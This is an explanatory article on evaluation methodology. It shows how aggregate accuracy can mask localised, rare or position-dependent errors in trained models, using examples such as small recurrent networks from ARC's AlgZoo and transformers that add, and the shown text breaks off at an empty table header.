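# Localised weaknesses behind high average accuracy in trained models, and how to test for them

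## What an average accuracy does not show

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has tuned on examples. Trained models include image classifiers, language models, and very small networks that only add or sort. People usually judge such a model by how often it is right. A model with a localised weakness can be right very often and still fail on much of one particular kind of input, such as X-rays from one hospital or questions that need several steps. Another model with the same score may fail only on rare, hard inputs, or on scattered inputs with no identifiable pattern. Telling these cases apart takes further experiments, because the score can be the same in all of them.

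Developers split their data into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they keep back to score it (Hardt, 2025, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). The aggregate accuracy is the share of correct answers over the whole test set. On MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the field regards the benchmark as essentially solved. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so that figure leaves about 13 errors. It does not show whether those errors are all badly written sevens or are spread across the digits.

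An error rate depends on the scoring rule and the input distribution as well as on the model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept a language model fixed and changed only the part of the scoring rule that extracts the final answer from its output. Measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the output was identical. The input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs. A test set is a sample from some input distribution, and its error rate is an estimate for that distribution only.

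A slice is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as "X-rays showing a chest drain". A tester must be able to check the property without looking at whether the model was right.

### The weighted average behind every total

Suppose a tester divides all inputs into slices that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Let $w_k$ be the share of inputs in slice $k$ and $e_k$ the error rate inside it. The overall error rate $E$ is then

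$$E = \sum_k w_k\, e_k .$$

Out of $N$ inputs, slice $k$ contains $w_k N$, and the model gets $w_k e_k N$ of them wrong. Adding these up over all slices and dividing by $N$ gives the formula.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A test set has 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A right and every B wrong. The error rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the accuracy is 90%. A system that got one point in ten wrong in each group would also score 90%. The remedy is to report results for each group separately, which the paper calls "disaggregated evaluation".

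Real audits produce splits nearly as lopsided. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find renewal codes in documents made of linked tables. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, an error rate of 36%. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three table lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% on questions that needed only one. Each kind made up half of the audit, so the three-lookup questions accounted for 52 of the 58 wrong answers.

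The same 58 errors can also be divided by where the needed rows stood in the tables. The model got 22.5% of questions wrong (18 errors) when those rows came late, and 50% (40 errors) when they did not. Group errors add up to the same total however a test set is divided, so a tester cannot use the total to work out which division matters. Repantis and colleagues included the long lookups deliberately to add difficulty, whereas they treat the effect of row position as an association specific to their experiment.

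No term in the sum can be negative, so the error rate in a slice cannot exceed $E / w_k$. At 90% accuracy, a slice that holds half of the inputs can have an error rate of at most 20%, but the model can get every input wrong in a slice that holds a tenth of them or less, as it does in group B. High aggregate accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a model does well on uncommon kinds of input, though it is good evidence about common ones.

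Two models can have the same accuracy and get different items right. Singh compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory, across 1,707 pairings of model and task. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the copy got different items right. The median share of items that changed across these 145 pairings was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh warns against reading much into that case, since gains and losses are more likely to balance by chance on a small test.

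### A network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers

The problem is easier to see in a very small network, such as the 432-parameter model $M_{16,10}$. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that tries to explain neural networks from their internal structure, published it in January 2026 as part of *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks. $M_{16,10}$ is trained to read ten numbers and output the position of the second-largest. In the sequence 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 2.1, −0.4, 1.5, 0.0, −0.7, 0.9, −2.0, the second-largest number is 1.5, after 2.1, so the right answer is the sixth position.

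The network is recurrent, which means that it reads the numbers one at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory, or hidden state, consists of 16 values that all start at zero. At each step the network multiplies the old state by one table of weights, adds the new number multiplied by another, and sets every negative result to zero:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right).$$

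Here $x_t$ is the incoming number, $h_t$ is the state before the network reads $x_t$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the tenth number, an output table of weights turns the state into ten scores, one for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The table $W^{hh}$ has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, $W^{hi}$ has 16, and the output table has 10 × 16 = 160, for a total of 432.

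ARC tests the network on sequences of ten numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network is right on 95.3% of these sequences, compared with 10% for random guessing. It is easier to test than any medical or language system because the tester knows the right answer for every input, knows the exact input distribution, and can generate as many new sequences as needed.

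The remaining 4.7% could have many shapes. One natural way to slice the inputs is by the position of the second-largest number. Because all ten numbers come independently from the same distribution, shuffling a sequence does not make it more or less probable, and the second-largest number is equally likely to stand at any of the ten positions. Every slice has a share of 0.1, and the identity becomes

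$$0.047 = 0.1\,(e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_{10}),$$

so the ten error rates must add up to 47%. Nothing else constrains them. All the patterns in the following table are hypothetical, and all of them give 95.3%.

| Hypothetical pattern | Error rate by position of the second-largest number |
|---|---|
| Flat | 4.7% at all ten positions |
| One bad position | 47% at one position, none at the other nine |
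| Weak ends | 23.5% at the first and at the last position, none between |
| Steady rise | 0.2% at the first position, one point more at each step, 9.2% at the tenth |
| One worse position among imperfect ones | 20% at one position, 3% at each of the other nine |

In a test of 10,000 random sequences, the network would make about 470 errors. If these were spread evenly across positions, each position's group of about 1,000 sequences would contain about 47. If only one position were weak, all 470 would fall in its group, and counting errors by position would show this.

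Errors can also be counted by how close a sequence is to having a different answer. The right answer changes when the second-largest number trades places with the largest or the third-largest, so the smaller of those two gaps measures this closeness. This gap is called the margin here, and a sequence with a very small margin is called a near-tie. The network might get 47% wrong among the tenth of sequences with the smallest margins, little better than a coin toss between two candidates, and nothing wrong elsewhere. Its overall error rate would then be 4.7%, the same as with one bad position. The margin does not depend on where the numbers stand, so if the errors depended on the margin alone, the error rate would be 4.7% at every position. A tester who counted errors only by position would wrongly conclude that they were spread evenly over all inputs.

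This pattern does occur in a smaller network of the same design. ARC trained a network with 10 parameters to do the task for two numbers, which amounts to picking the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000 inputs. ARC worked out from the weights that those errors lie in a thin wedge beside the line where the two numbers are equal. The wedge widens away from zero because networks of this design have no constant terms. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles every score without changing the answer, so whether the network errs depends on the gap between the two numbers relative to their size.

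That result does not apply to the 432-parameter network, which has to track far more over ten steps. ARC has worked out what some of that network's neurons compute but does not claim to understand the whole, and it reports the 95.3% accuracy as a single figure. Each pattern above therefore remains possible until someone measures it.

### Why the pattern matters

A change in the mix of inputs can change the average without any change to the model. Suppose the second-largest number is at the ninth position in half of a user's sequences and spread evenly over the other nine positions in the rest, while the sequences within each slice stay the same. A network with the flat pattern keeps its 4.7% error rate. If all its errors occurred when the second-largest number was at the ninth position, the rate would rise to 0.5 × 47% = 23.5%. If they all occurred when it was at the third, the rate would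 fall to about 2.6%, which would look like an improvement in the network.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated a mismatch of this kind with TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables. Two groups each supplied 45% of the training data and two supplied 5% each, while the test data had all four in equal parts. Accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups but was about 31% on the worst group, so the other three averaged about 78%. A test set with the same proportions as the training data would have made this weakness look minor, because a group with an error rate of 69% adds only 3.5 points to the overall error rate when it makes up 5% of the inputs, compared with 17 points when it makes up 25%.

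Often the error rates inside the slices move as well. Writing $w'_k$ and $e'_k$ for the new shares and rates, the change in the total splits exactly into two parts:

$$E' - E = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, e_k + \sum_k w'_k\,(e'_k - e_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old error rates, and the second is the effect of the new error rates. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar split at the level of individual inputs, separating changes in which inputs arrive from changes in how inputs relate to correct outcomes. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the patient mix is the same and the whole loss falls on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for them has dropped by 20 points, even though the two-point drop overall may not matter clinically.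 *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a separate term for inputs that were rare or absent in training, which is useful because the old test set has few examples for estimating their error rate. In the second-largest task, the ten numbers determine the correct answer, so the relation between inputs and correct outcomes cannot change and only the mix of inputs can.

The right repair also depends on the pattern of errors. If the 432-parameter network failed at one position, it would make sense to try adding training sequences with the second-largest number there. Those sequences would be a poor remedy for errors on near-ties, which call for finer discrimination at every position. Sometimes the fault lies outside the model's reasoning. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), some answers scored zero because the output hit its length limit before a final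 answer appeared. Among 300 paired observations of a DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, this happened five times with a limit of 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) and never with a limit of 8,192. For those five, it makes sense to try a longer limit before any retraining.

There may also be no single weakness to repair. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a manual check of the 81 lowest-scoring outputs among 1,500 test cases, or about 5%. Many were not errors and differed only in wording or level of detail. The real errors included omitted repairs, wrong repair actions and wrong parts, with no dominant type, and the paper concludes that work on one failure mode would bring little improvement. That conclusion is reasonable, but the categories describe the wrong outputs rather than the inputs that led to them, so the model could still be weak on a particular group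 of inputs.

Anyone looking inside a network for the cause of its errors especially needs to know their pattern, because that is what has to be explained. In the 432-parameter network, each position has its own row of 16 weights in the output table. Faulty weights in one row would be a plausible cause if errors clustered at that position, but would explain very little if the errors were near-ties at all ten positions. The accuracy figure does not distinguish these cases. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all reached 100% accuracy and looked in each for the smallest set of components that carried the task's key variable. At one fixed threshold, that set had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

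ARC's standard for an explanation is that it should estimate the network's performance from its weights, not from trying out examples. Because such an estimate could be close for a single network by chance, ARC asks that a method do well on average over many networks. A stricter check, based on the identity, would compare the estimate with the network's actual performance on each slice. This would expose an estimate that reached 95.3% by putting too many errors in one slice and too few in another.

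## The competing hypotheses and what each predicts

The 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of its sequences wrong. Those errors could be scattered, or they could come from rare edge cases, a masked localised weakness, position-specific degradation or a boundary effect. Each of these five hypotheses is a claim about error rates, so a tester can state it exactly and predict what an experiment should show if it is true.

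Here, $n$ is the number of test inputs and $E$ is the overall error rate. A slice $S$ holds a share $p$ of all inputs. The error rate is $e_S$ inside the slice and $e_{\bar S}$ outside it.

### Scattered errors

Errors are scattered when they follow no property that the tester can state. To make this exact, the tester writes down a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of slices. The hypothesis is then

$$e_S = E \quad \text{for every slice } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C}.$$

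The null hypothesis is that errors are scattered across a chosen collection of slices, and a tester keeps it until the data contradict it. The collection must be specified because a network with no random element always gives the same answer to the same input. Its errors therefore form a fixed set, and a slice made of exactly those inputs has an error rate of 100%. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) meets the same limit. It requires a model's predictions to be unbiased on every group in a chosen class. Ideally the class would include every possible group, but passing that test would mean learning the right answer to every input, which is impossible from a small sample. A tester can therefore describe errors as scattered only with respect to the properties someone has checked.

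Some real errors look scattered. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) examined the mistakes that models labelling each part of an image made on people and bicycles in several datasets. In one dataset, ACDC, human evaluators found only random errors, although they would have missed any pattern that people cannot recognise in an image. To test methods that search for weak slices, *Domino* (2022) simulates a model's predictions, because a trained model might have other weak slices that nobody planned. It places the errors outside the chosen slices at random, so the null hypothesis is true there by design.

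*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) uses "random" more loosely, for errors with no common cause, such as novel misspellings, and recommends documenting them rather than trying to eliminate them. Its examples also include extremely rare contexts. If a tester can describe such a context, it belongs under rare edge cases, because the tester can construct more examples and measure the error rate.

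### Rare failures and masked weaknesses

A rare edge-case failure and a masked localised weakness both involve a slice with a high error rate. They differ in how many members of the slice the test set contains. A random test of $n$ inputs contains $np$ of them on average, and the probability that it contains none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

A rare edge-case failure has a high $e_S$ on a hard condition with $np$ near zero. For example, a slice that holds one input in 100,000 has an expected count of 0.1 in a test of 10,000 inputs. There is a 90% chance that the test contains no such input, in which case the model could fail on all of them without adding an error to its score. A masked localised weakness has $e_S$ well above $e_{\bar S}$ with $np$ large. A slice that holds a tenth of the inputs has about 1,000 members in the same test, so the results already contain evidence of a weakness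 there, and only the averaging hides it.

The label therefore depends on the test as well as the model. In a test with ten million inputs, the slice that makes up one in 100,000 would have about 100 members, and breaking the results down by slice would reveal the failure.

A rare slice also cannot explain many errors, since it adds at most $p$ to the overall error rate. To account for all of the 432-parameter network's errors, a single slice would have to contain at least 4.7% of the inputs. Near-ties could still explain these errors, but only if the network fails on fairly common ones, such as the tenth of sequences with the smallest margins. Such a failure would be a masked weakness by the definitions here. The network may also have rare failures that an ordinary test does not show.

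Researchers differ on what a weak slice should be worse than. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare it with the whole population and require the gap to exceed a threshold. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compare it with the rest of the data, as this section does. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the slice, the two gaps are related by

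$$e_S - E = (1-p)\,(e_S - e_{\bar S}).$$

For a small slice, the gap between its accuracy and the overall average is almost the same as the gap between its accuracy and that of the remaining inputs. For a slice that holds half of the inputs, the first gap is only half the second. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between images of the same class with and without an attribute. This stops an attribute from looking harmful merely because it often appears in a difficult class.

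Plumb and colleagues also require the images in a slice to share one concept that people can recognise. A random set of misclassified images has a high error rate but is not a weak slice in their sense. Even for a real concept, the measured error rate can be misleading if examples are selected based on the model's errors. In their example, a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, but its accuracy on them looks like zero if a search returns only the 10% it misclassifies.

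### Position and boundary effects

A position effect is a difference in error with the content held fixed. Let $\mathrm{err}(c,k)$ be 1 if the model is wrong when content $c$ stands at position $k$, and 0 if it is right. The effect of moving content from position $j$ to position $k$ is

$$\Delta_{j \to k} = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \big[\mathrm{err}(c,k) - \mathrm{err}(c,j)\big],$$

with the length of the input and the filler held constant. Filler is material around the task that the model does not need to solve it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, use this definition with school mathematics problems. They place a problem in the middle or at the end of a long text and compare accuracy only between texts of equal length and with the same type of filler. Their experiment has a factorial design, which means that it covers every combination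 of position, filler and length.

In the second-largest task, the content is a set of ten values and the position is where the second-largest value appears. Moving that value displaces another, so the tester can shuffle the other nine for each trial and average the results. This keeps any particular arrangement of the nine from affecting the comparison.

A boundary effect is a position effect in which the error depends on the distance from an edge. In an input of length $L$, an item at position $k$ is $L-k$ places from the end. If all inputs have the same length, position and distance from the end determine each other, so the tester must vary the length to distinguish their effects. Suppose a model fails at the ninth of ten positions, and the tester extends the input to twenty. The failures should stay at the ninth position if they depend on the count from the start, move to the nineteenth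 if they depend on the distance from the end, and move to the eighteenth if they depend on relative position. A boundary effect at the start is harder to isolate, because distance from the start is just another way of counting position. There, a boundary effect is a position effect that fades within a few places.

Language models have another edge, the limit of the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured input length as a fraction of that limit. When inputs filled up to half of the window, accuracy was lower for information in the middle than for information at either end. When inputs filled more of the window, accuracy at the start fell to or below that in the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. A test at one length would have shown only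 one of these patterns.

This test can't be run cleanly on the 432-parameter network. Its output table has ten rows, so it cannot output an eleventh position, and sequences of fewer than ten numbers are unlike anything in its training. If its errors clustered at the last position, a tester could not determine whether they were tied to the tenth position itself or to the end of the sequence.

### The predictions side by side

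Each row of the table assumes that one hypothesis explains all the errors. A larger random sample adds inputs from the same distribution, while targeted sampling adds inputs that meet a suspected condition. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) samples heavily from regions where failures concentrate, then estimates the overall error rate by weighting each result by how often that input actually occurs. In the length column, the item stays at the same distance from the start while the tester adds or removes filler after it.

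| Hypothesis | Larger random sample | Targeted sampling | Breakdown by slice | Moving fixed content | Changing length, item fixed | Varying the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | Same rate, no pattern | Same rate as overall | Equal rates, apart from chance | Single answers may change, the average does not | No change on average | Same rate at every margin |
| Rare edge-case failure | A few failures that share a condition; total barely moves | High rate under the hard condition | Slice empty or nearly empty | No change | No change | Sharp rise near zero if the condition is a near-tie, otherwise flat |
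| Masked localised weakness | Same overall rate, firmer estimate for the weak slice | Same high rate that the slice already had | One slice clearly worse | No change, unless the slice depends on position | No change, unless the slice depends on length | Slice worse at every margin, unless the margin defines it |
| Position-specific degradation | Same overall rate | High rate at the weak position | Rates differ by position | Rate changes | No change | Gap between positions at every margin |
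| Boundary effect (end of input) | Same overall rate | High rate near the end | Highest rates near the end | Rate changes with distance from the end | Rate changes as the end moves | Gap near the end at every margin |

ARC's 10-parameter network illustrates the row on rare edge cases. It picks the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 inputs. When the two numbers are nearly equal, the network multiplies each by a separate factor before comparing them, and ARC found that the two factors agree to about one part in 2,048. Errors can therefore occur only when the numbers are about that close.

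A random test of 1,000 pairs has a 93% chance of containing no errors, and breaking the results down by margin would probably show no pairs in the error-prone band. A random test of 130,000 pairs would contain about ten errors, all near-ties. If the tester drew pairs only from the band, the model would get about half of them wrong. As the relative gap shrank, the error rate would stay at zero until the gap reached roughly one part in 2,048 and then jump.

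For the row on position-specific degradation, suppose the 432-parameter network got 47% of sequences wrong when the second-largest number was ninth, and none otherwise. Testing more random sequences would leave the overall error rate at about 4.7%. The rate would be 47% in a sample containing only sequences with that number in ninth place, and also in the ninth-place group of an ordinary breakdown by position. Neither result would show that position is the cause, since those sequences might differ in some other way. To test that, the tester takes sequences that the network gets right with the second-largest number in third place, and moves that number to ninth. If position is the cause, about 47% of the answers should become wrong. If the errors appeared only in sequences with small margins, position would be only part of the explanation.

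### Hypotheses that hold together

The 10-parameter network matches its row of the table except in one cell. Swapping its two input numbers keeps the margin the same but corrects every wrong answer. The errors lie in a thin wedge on one side of the line where the numbers are equal, and a swap moves the pair to the other side, where the network is right. The errors therefore depend on the combination of margin and order.

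An interaction of this kind can mislead a tester who examines one property at a time. Suppose the 432-parameter network failed only when the margin was in the smallest fifth (a near-tie) and the second-largest number was in the last five positions, and that it failed on 47% of those sequences. They make up a tenth of all sequences, so the overall failure rate would be 4.7%. A breakdown by position would show 9.4% for the late half and zero for the early half, which looks like a position effect. A breakdown by margin would show 23.5% for near-ties and zero for the rest, which looks like an ordinary weakness on near-ties. Only a breakdown by both properties would show 47% in one combination and zero in the other three.

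The size of an interaction is the difference between two differences. In this example, moving the number from early to late raises the error rate by 47 points among near-ties and doesn't change it among other sequences, so the interaction is 47 points. Zhang and colleagues found a larger interaction in the language model MiMo-v2-Flash. In texts of about 64,000 tokens, its accuracy was 88 points lower when the problem was in the middle than when it was at the end if the filler was other problems with worked solutions, but 2 points higher if the filler was unrelated prose.

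Interactions also complicate experiments that try to choose between content and position. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) inserted a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of 500 worked solutions and measured how often a model followed it. In a subsample of 100, the model followed the wrong answer at the end 32% of the time, but never when a sentence without an answer replaced it. Across the full set, the wrong answer raised the rate only when placed at the end, which suggests that the effect needs both a wrong answer and the final position. This interaction fits the results better than the paper's conclusion that content drives the effect rather than position.

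### Confounds

In natural documents, the author decides where the relevant passage goes, so position often goes together with difficulty, and either could cause a model's errors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that measurements based on task results mix a model's own position bias with the difficulty of the task and the length of the text. Moving the same content to different positions removes much of this problem, but the surrounding text still affects the results. In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the errors on problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end. They accept that some of what they call positional sensitivity may be interference from distracting material.

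Random numbers do not remove every such link. In the second-largest task the margin is independent of position, but the order of the two largest numbers is not. If the second-largest number stands at position $k$, the largest is equally likely to be at any of the other nine positions, and $k-1$ of those come earlier. Suppose the network were wrong 9.4% of the time when the largest number came first and never when it came second. The error rate at position $k$ would be

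$$e_k = 9.4\% \times \frac{k-1}{9},$$

which climbs from zero at the first position to 9.4% at the tenth. That is within 0.2 points of the hypothetical "steady rise" described earlier, although position itself has no effect. Shuffling the other nine numbers would not expose the mistake. The tester has to compare positions separately for each order, and would then find 9.4% at every position from the second to the tenth when the largest number came first.

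Wrong labels can imitate a weakness too. If a task has two possible answers, the true error rate in a slice is $e$, and a fraction $q$ of its labels are wrong independently of the model's mistakes, the measured error rate is

$$e(1-q) + (1-e)\,q.$$

If a model's true error rate is 2% and a tenth of the labels are wrong, its measured error rate is 11.6%. Wrong labels are often spread unevenly, although when they are spread evenly they look like scattered errors by the model. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports that mistakes in data collected from scientific papers cluster by paper, by publication era and by whether the value came from text, a table or a scanned image. A slice of scanned tables could therefore look weak only because its labels are bad.

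Wrong labels in the training data, by contrast, can create a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues deliberately mislabelled chosen kinds of image in training and kept the test labels correct. The resulting classifiers were almost always wrong on those kinds and about 99% accurate elsewhere. If the same mistake is in both the training and the test labels, the test can hide the weakness by marking the model's wrong answers as right. The second-largest task avoids both problems because a program can compute every label.

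Random variation between training runs is the remaining confound. Training usually begins from random parameters, so repeating it produces a different network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 image classifiers with the same recipe on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so most of the apparent difference was luck with particular images. A weak slice in a single run could also be due to this kind of luck.

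Jordan also found that errors on different images were close to independent across runs, except after short training. Independent errors are not necessarily scattered in the sense used here, because some images were persistently harder than others. One image was classified correctly in 36% of runs and another in 61%. A slice full of hard images would be weak in nearly every run, even if each run failed on a different selection of them.

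Testing a network on fresh data shows whether its weakness is real, and testing other networks from the same recipe shows whether the recipe tends to produce that weakness. ARC has published five more networks with the same architecture as the 432-parameter one, trained from different random seeds. A weakness in only one of these networks would still be real, but it would have to be explained by something particular to that network's weights.

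### Results that would count against each hypothesis

One slice of the data, chosen in advance, with a clearly higher error rate on fresh data is enough to refute the hypothesis that errors are scattered. Equal error rates across many slices support that hypothesis only for the slices tested.

High accuracy on inputs that meet the hard condition counts against a rare edge-case failure. If the model gets all 300 such inputs in a test right, its error rate on inputs of that kind is unlikely to exceed 1%. A clean result on an ordinary test is no evidence when $np$ is near zero. If a test contains many members of the slice and the model does no worse on them than on other inputs, that counts against a masked localised weakness. If the model does worse on the slice but the gap disappears among inputs of equal difficulty, the model does have a weakness, but the tester has attributed it to the wrong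 property.

The hypothesis of position-specific degradation fails if moving the same content leaves the error rate unchanged. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found only a small change. Across 11 model configurations, accuracy was 0.022 higher with the relevant items at the end of a ten-item prompt than at the start. The probability of a gap that large by chance was 3.3% for this comparison alone, but 9.8% after correction for the five planned comparisons. The experiment also found no dip in the middle, though it had little power to detect a small one. Its prompts were only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long, so it is evidence against a large position effect in short prompts but provides little evidence about long ones.

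If lengthening an input leaves the errors at the same positions, counted from the start, they are not a boundary effect at the end of the input. If it raises the error rate equally at every position, the cause is the input's length rather than closeness to the end.

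## Rare edge-case failures and how to sample for them

To test a model on a rare condition, a tester must name the condition, work out how rare it is and construct inputs that meet it. This is easy for addition, because a program can compute every right answer and the hardest sums have a known form.

### Carries that cascade

When the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more, the column carries 1 into the column on its left. Usually the carry goes no further. But if the digits in the next column add up to exactly 9, the carry raises the total to 10 and moves on to the column after that. A cascading carry, or cascade, is a carry that passes through several such columns. In 27,436 + 72,568, the units give 6 + 8 = 14 and the other four columns each add up to 9, so the carry passes through all four and the answer is 100,004.

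If the last digit of the second number is 2 instead of 8, the units add up to 8 and no carry starts. The answer is then 99,998, so changing one input digit changes every digit of the answer. Most language models write the leading digit first, so a model has to work out whether the units produce a carry before it writes anything.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. With random digits, then, a column sums to 9 with probability 0.1 and generates a carry with probability 0.45. The probability that a carry starts in the units column and passes through the next four columns is

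$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045.$$

A test of 10,000 random five-digit sums contains 0.45 of these on average, and there is a 64% chance that it contains none.

Shorter cascades are more common, partly because they can start in more places. A carry that passes through two columns can start in the units, tens or hundreds. No two of these can happen in the same addition, because one column would have to sum to 9 and also generate a carry, so the total probability is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.0135.

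| Columns the carry passes through | Example | Share of random five-digit sums | Expected number in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 20,136 + 51,268 = 71,404 | 17.4% | 1,739 |
| At least two | 20,436 + 51,568 = 72,004 | 1.35% | 135 |
| At least three | 27,436 + 52,568 = 80,004 | 0.09% | 9 |
| Four | 27,436 + 72,568 = 100,004 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |

A test of 10,000 sums contains about 135 cascades of two or more columns, so a model that failed on all of them would have a masked weakness. If it failed only on four-column cascades, that would be a rare edge-case failure.

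### Small transformers that add

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a very small, one-layer transformer, the network design behind most language models, on five-digit addition. They measured its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives the right digit a low probability. Loss was low on sums such as 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, and high on sums such as 445 + 555, where it passes through two. They predicted this failure by analysing the network's algorithm, then confirmed it by experiment.

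The failure was also visible in the training curves. The loss fluctuated far more for sums in which a carry meets a column that adds up to 9 than for other sums, and Quirke and Barez attribute this to cascades. Each training step used only 64 sums, so only some steps would have included a cascade.

The network had this weakness even though its training data contained extra cascades. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, went further and enriched 60% of the training data with hard cases. They produced cascades by changing random digits of one number so that those columns summed to 9. Adding more cascades sped up training but did not lower the final loss. Giving a one-layer network more attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, did not lower it either, but a second layer with three attention heads did. The one-layer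 network got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong, while a two-layer network with the same random seed got none wrong after half as many training steps.

The second layer clearly mattered, but the paper reports no two-layer network trained only on random sums, so it is unclear how much the enriched data contributed to the final accuracy. It probably helped, because the two-layer network trained on about 960,000 sums, which would have included only about 43 four-column cascades if they had all been random.

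The one-layer network's error rate of 1.26% is also hard to interpret, because Quirke and colleagues do not say whether the test sums were random or had the same enriched mix as the training data. Cascades of two or more columns make up 1.35% of random sums, so if the test sums were random, the network could have failed on nearly every such cascade. If the test used the enriched mix, cascades were much more common, and the network must have got many of them right.

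Subtraction produced an even rarer failure. When an early network subtracted a number from itself, it answered −000000 instead of +000000. Two random six-digit numbers are identical only once in a million times, so Quirke and colleagues raised the frequency of this case in training to 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the rate under random sampling.

### How much a test without failures can establish

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that it is zero. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is about $\exp(-ne)$, the same formula as for the chance of missing a rare slice. This chance is 5% when $ne = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so any error rate above about $3/n$ would produce a test without failures less than 5% of the time. No failures in $n$ trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, which is known as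 the rule of three.

For a million trials, the bound is 3 errors per million. Quirke and colleagues give $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$ per million for their networks with no failures, because they use a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. One of their six-digit addition networks made two errors in a million, which gives an interval from 0.24 to 7.2 per million. That overlaps the interval for a network that made none, so the test does not show which of the two is better.

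The bound applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. A million random five-digit sums contain about 45 four-column cascades. If the network gets them all right, the rule of three only bounds its error rate on such cascades at 3/45, or about 7%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 cascades without an error, which would require about 67 million random sums.

Random tests are likely to miss sums in which a carry passes through many columns. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,448 = 1,000,000,003, the carry passes through eight columns, which happens in about one in 222 million random nine-digit sums. A test of a million random sums would almost certainly contain none. Quirke and colleagues report that their networks solve cascades of this kind, which a random test of that size could not have shown. But one right answer is weak evidence, because a network that failed on 95% of these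 cascades would still have a 5% chance of getting one right.

The trials also have to be independent draws from the condition being tested. Three hundred slight variations on one sum do not justify a 1% bound for cascades in general.

### Constructing the hard cases

To construct a four-column cascade, a tester picks the units digits from the 45 pairs that add up to 10 or more, and the digits in each of the other columns from the 10 pairs that add up to 9. This gives 45 × 10⁴ = 450,000 possible sums, less than half as many as Quirke and colleagues used to test each network. The tester can run all of them and get the exact error rate rather than a bound. Longer sums have too many cascades to run, but picking each column's digits at random from the same pairs gives a fairer sample than a few memorable examples made of 5s and 4s.

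The tester should pair each cascade with a sum that differs only in the units column, so that no carry starts. For example, 27,436 + 72,568 would be paired with 27,436 + 72,562. If the network fails on both, its difficulty is with columns that add up to 9, whether or not a carry reaches them. The tester should also run equal numbers of cascades of each length to find the length at which errors begin.

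In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained separate small transformers to add two, three or four random numbers from 0 to 999. They took versions with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary sums and tested them on constructed ones. One test set had the largest possible carry out of every column, as in 999 + 999. Another used three-digit numbers that differed only in their last digit, and a third used sums with a total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. The table shows their reported accuracies. The figures in brackets are the shares of random sums that meet each condition, calculated from the digit probabilities.

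| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
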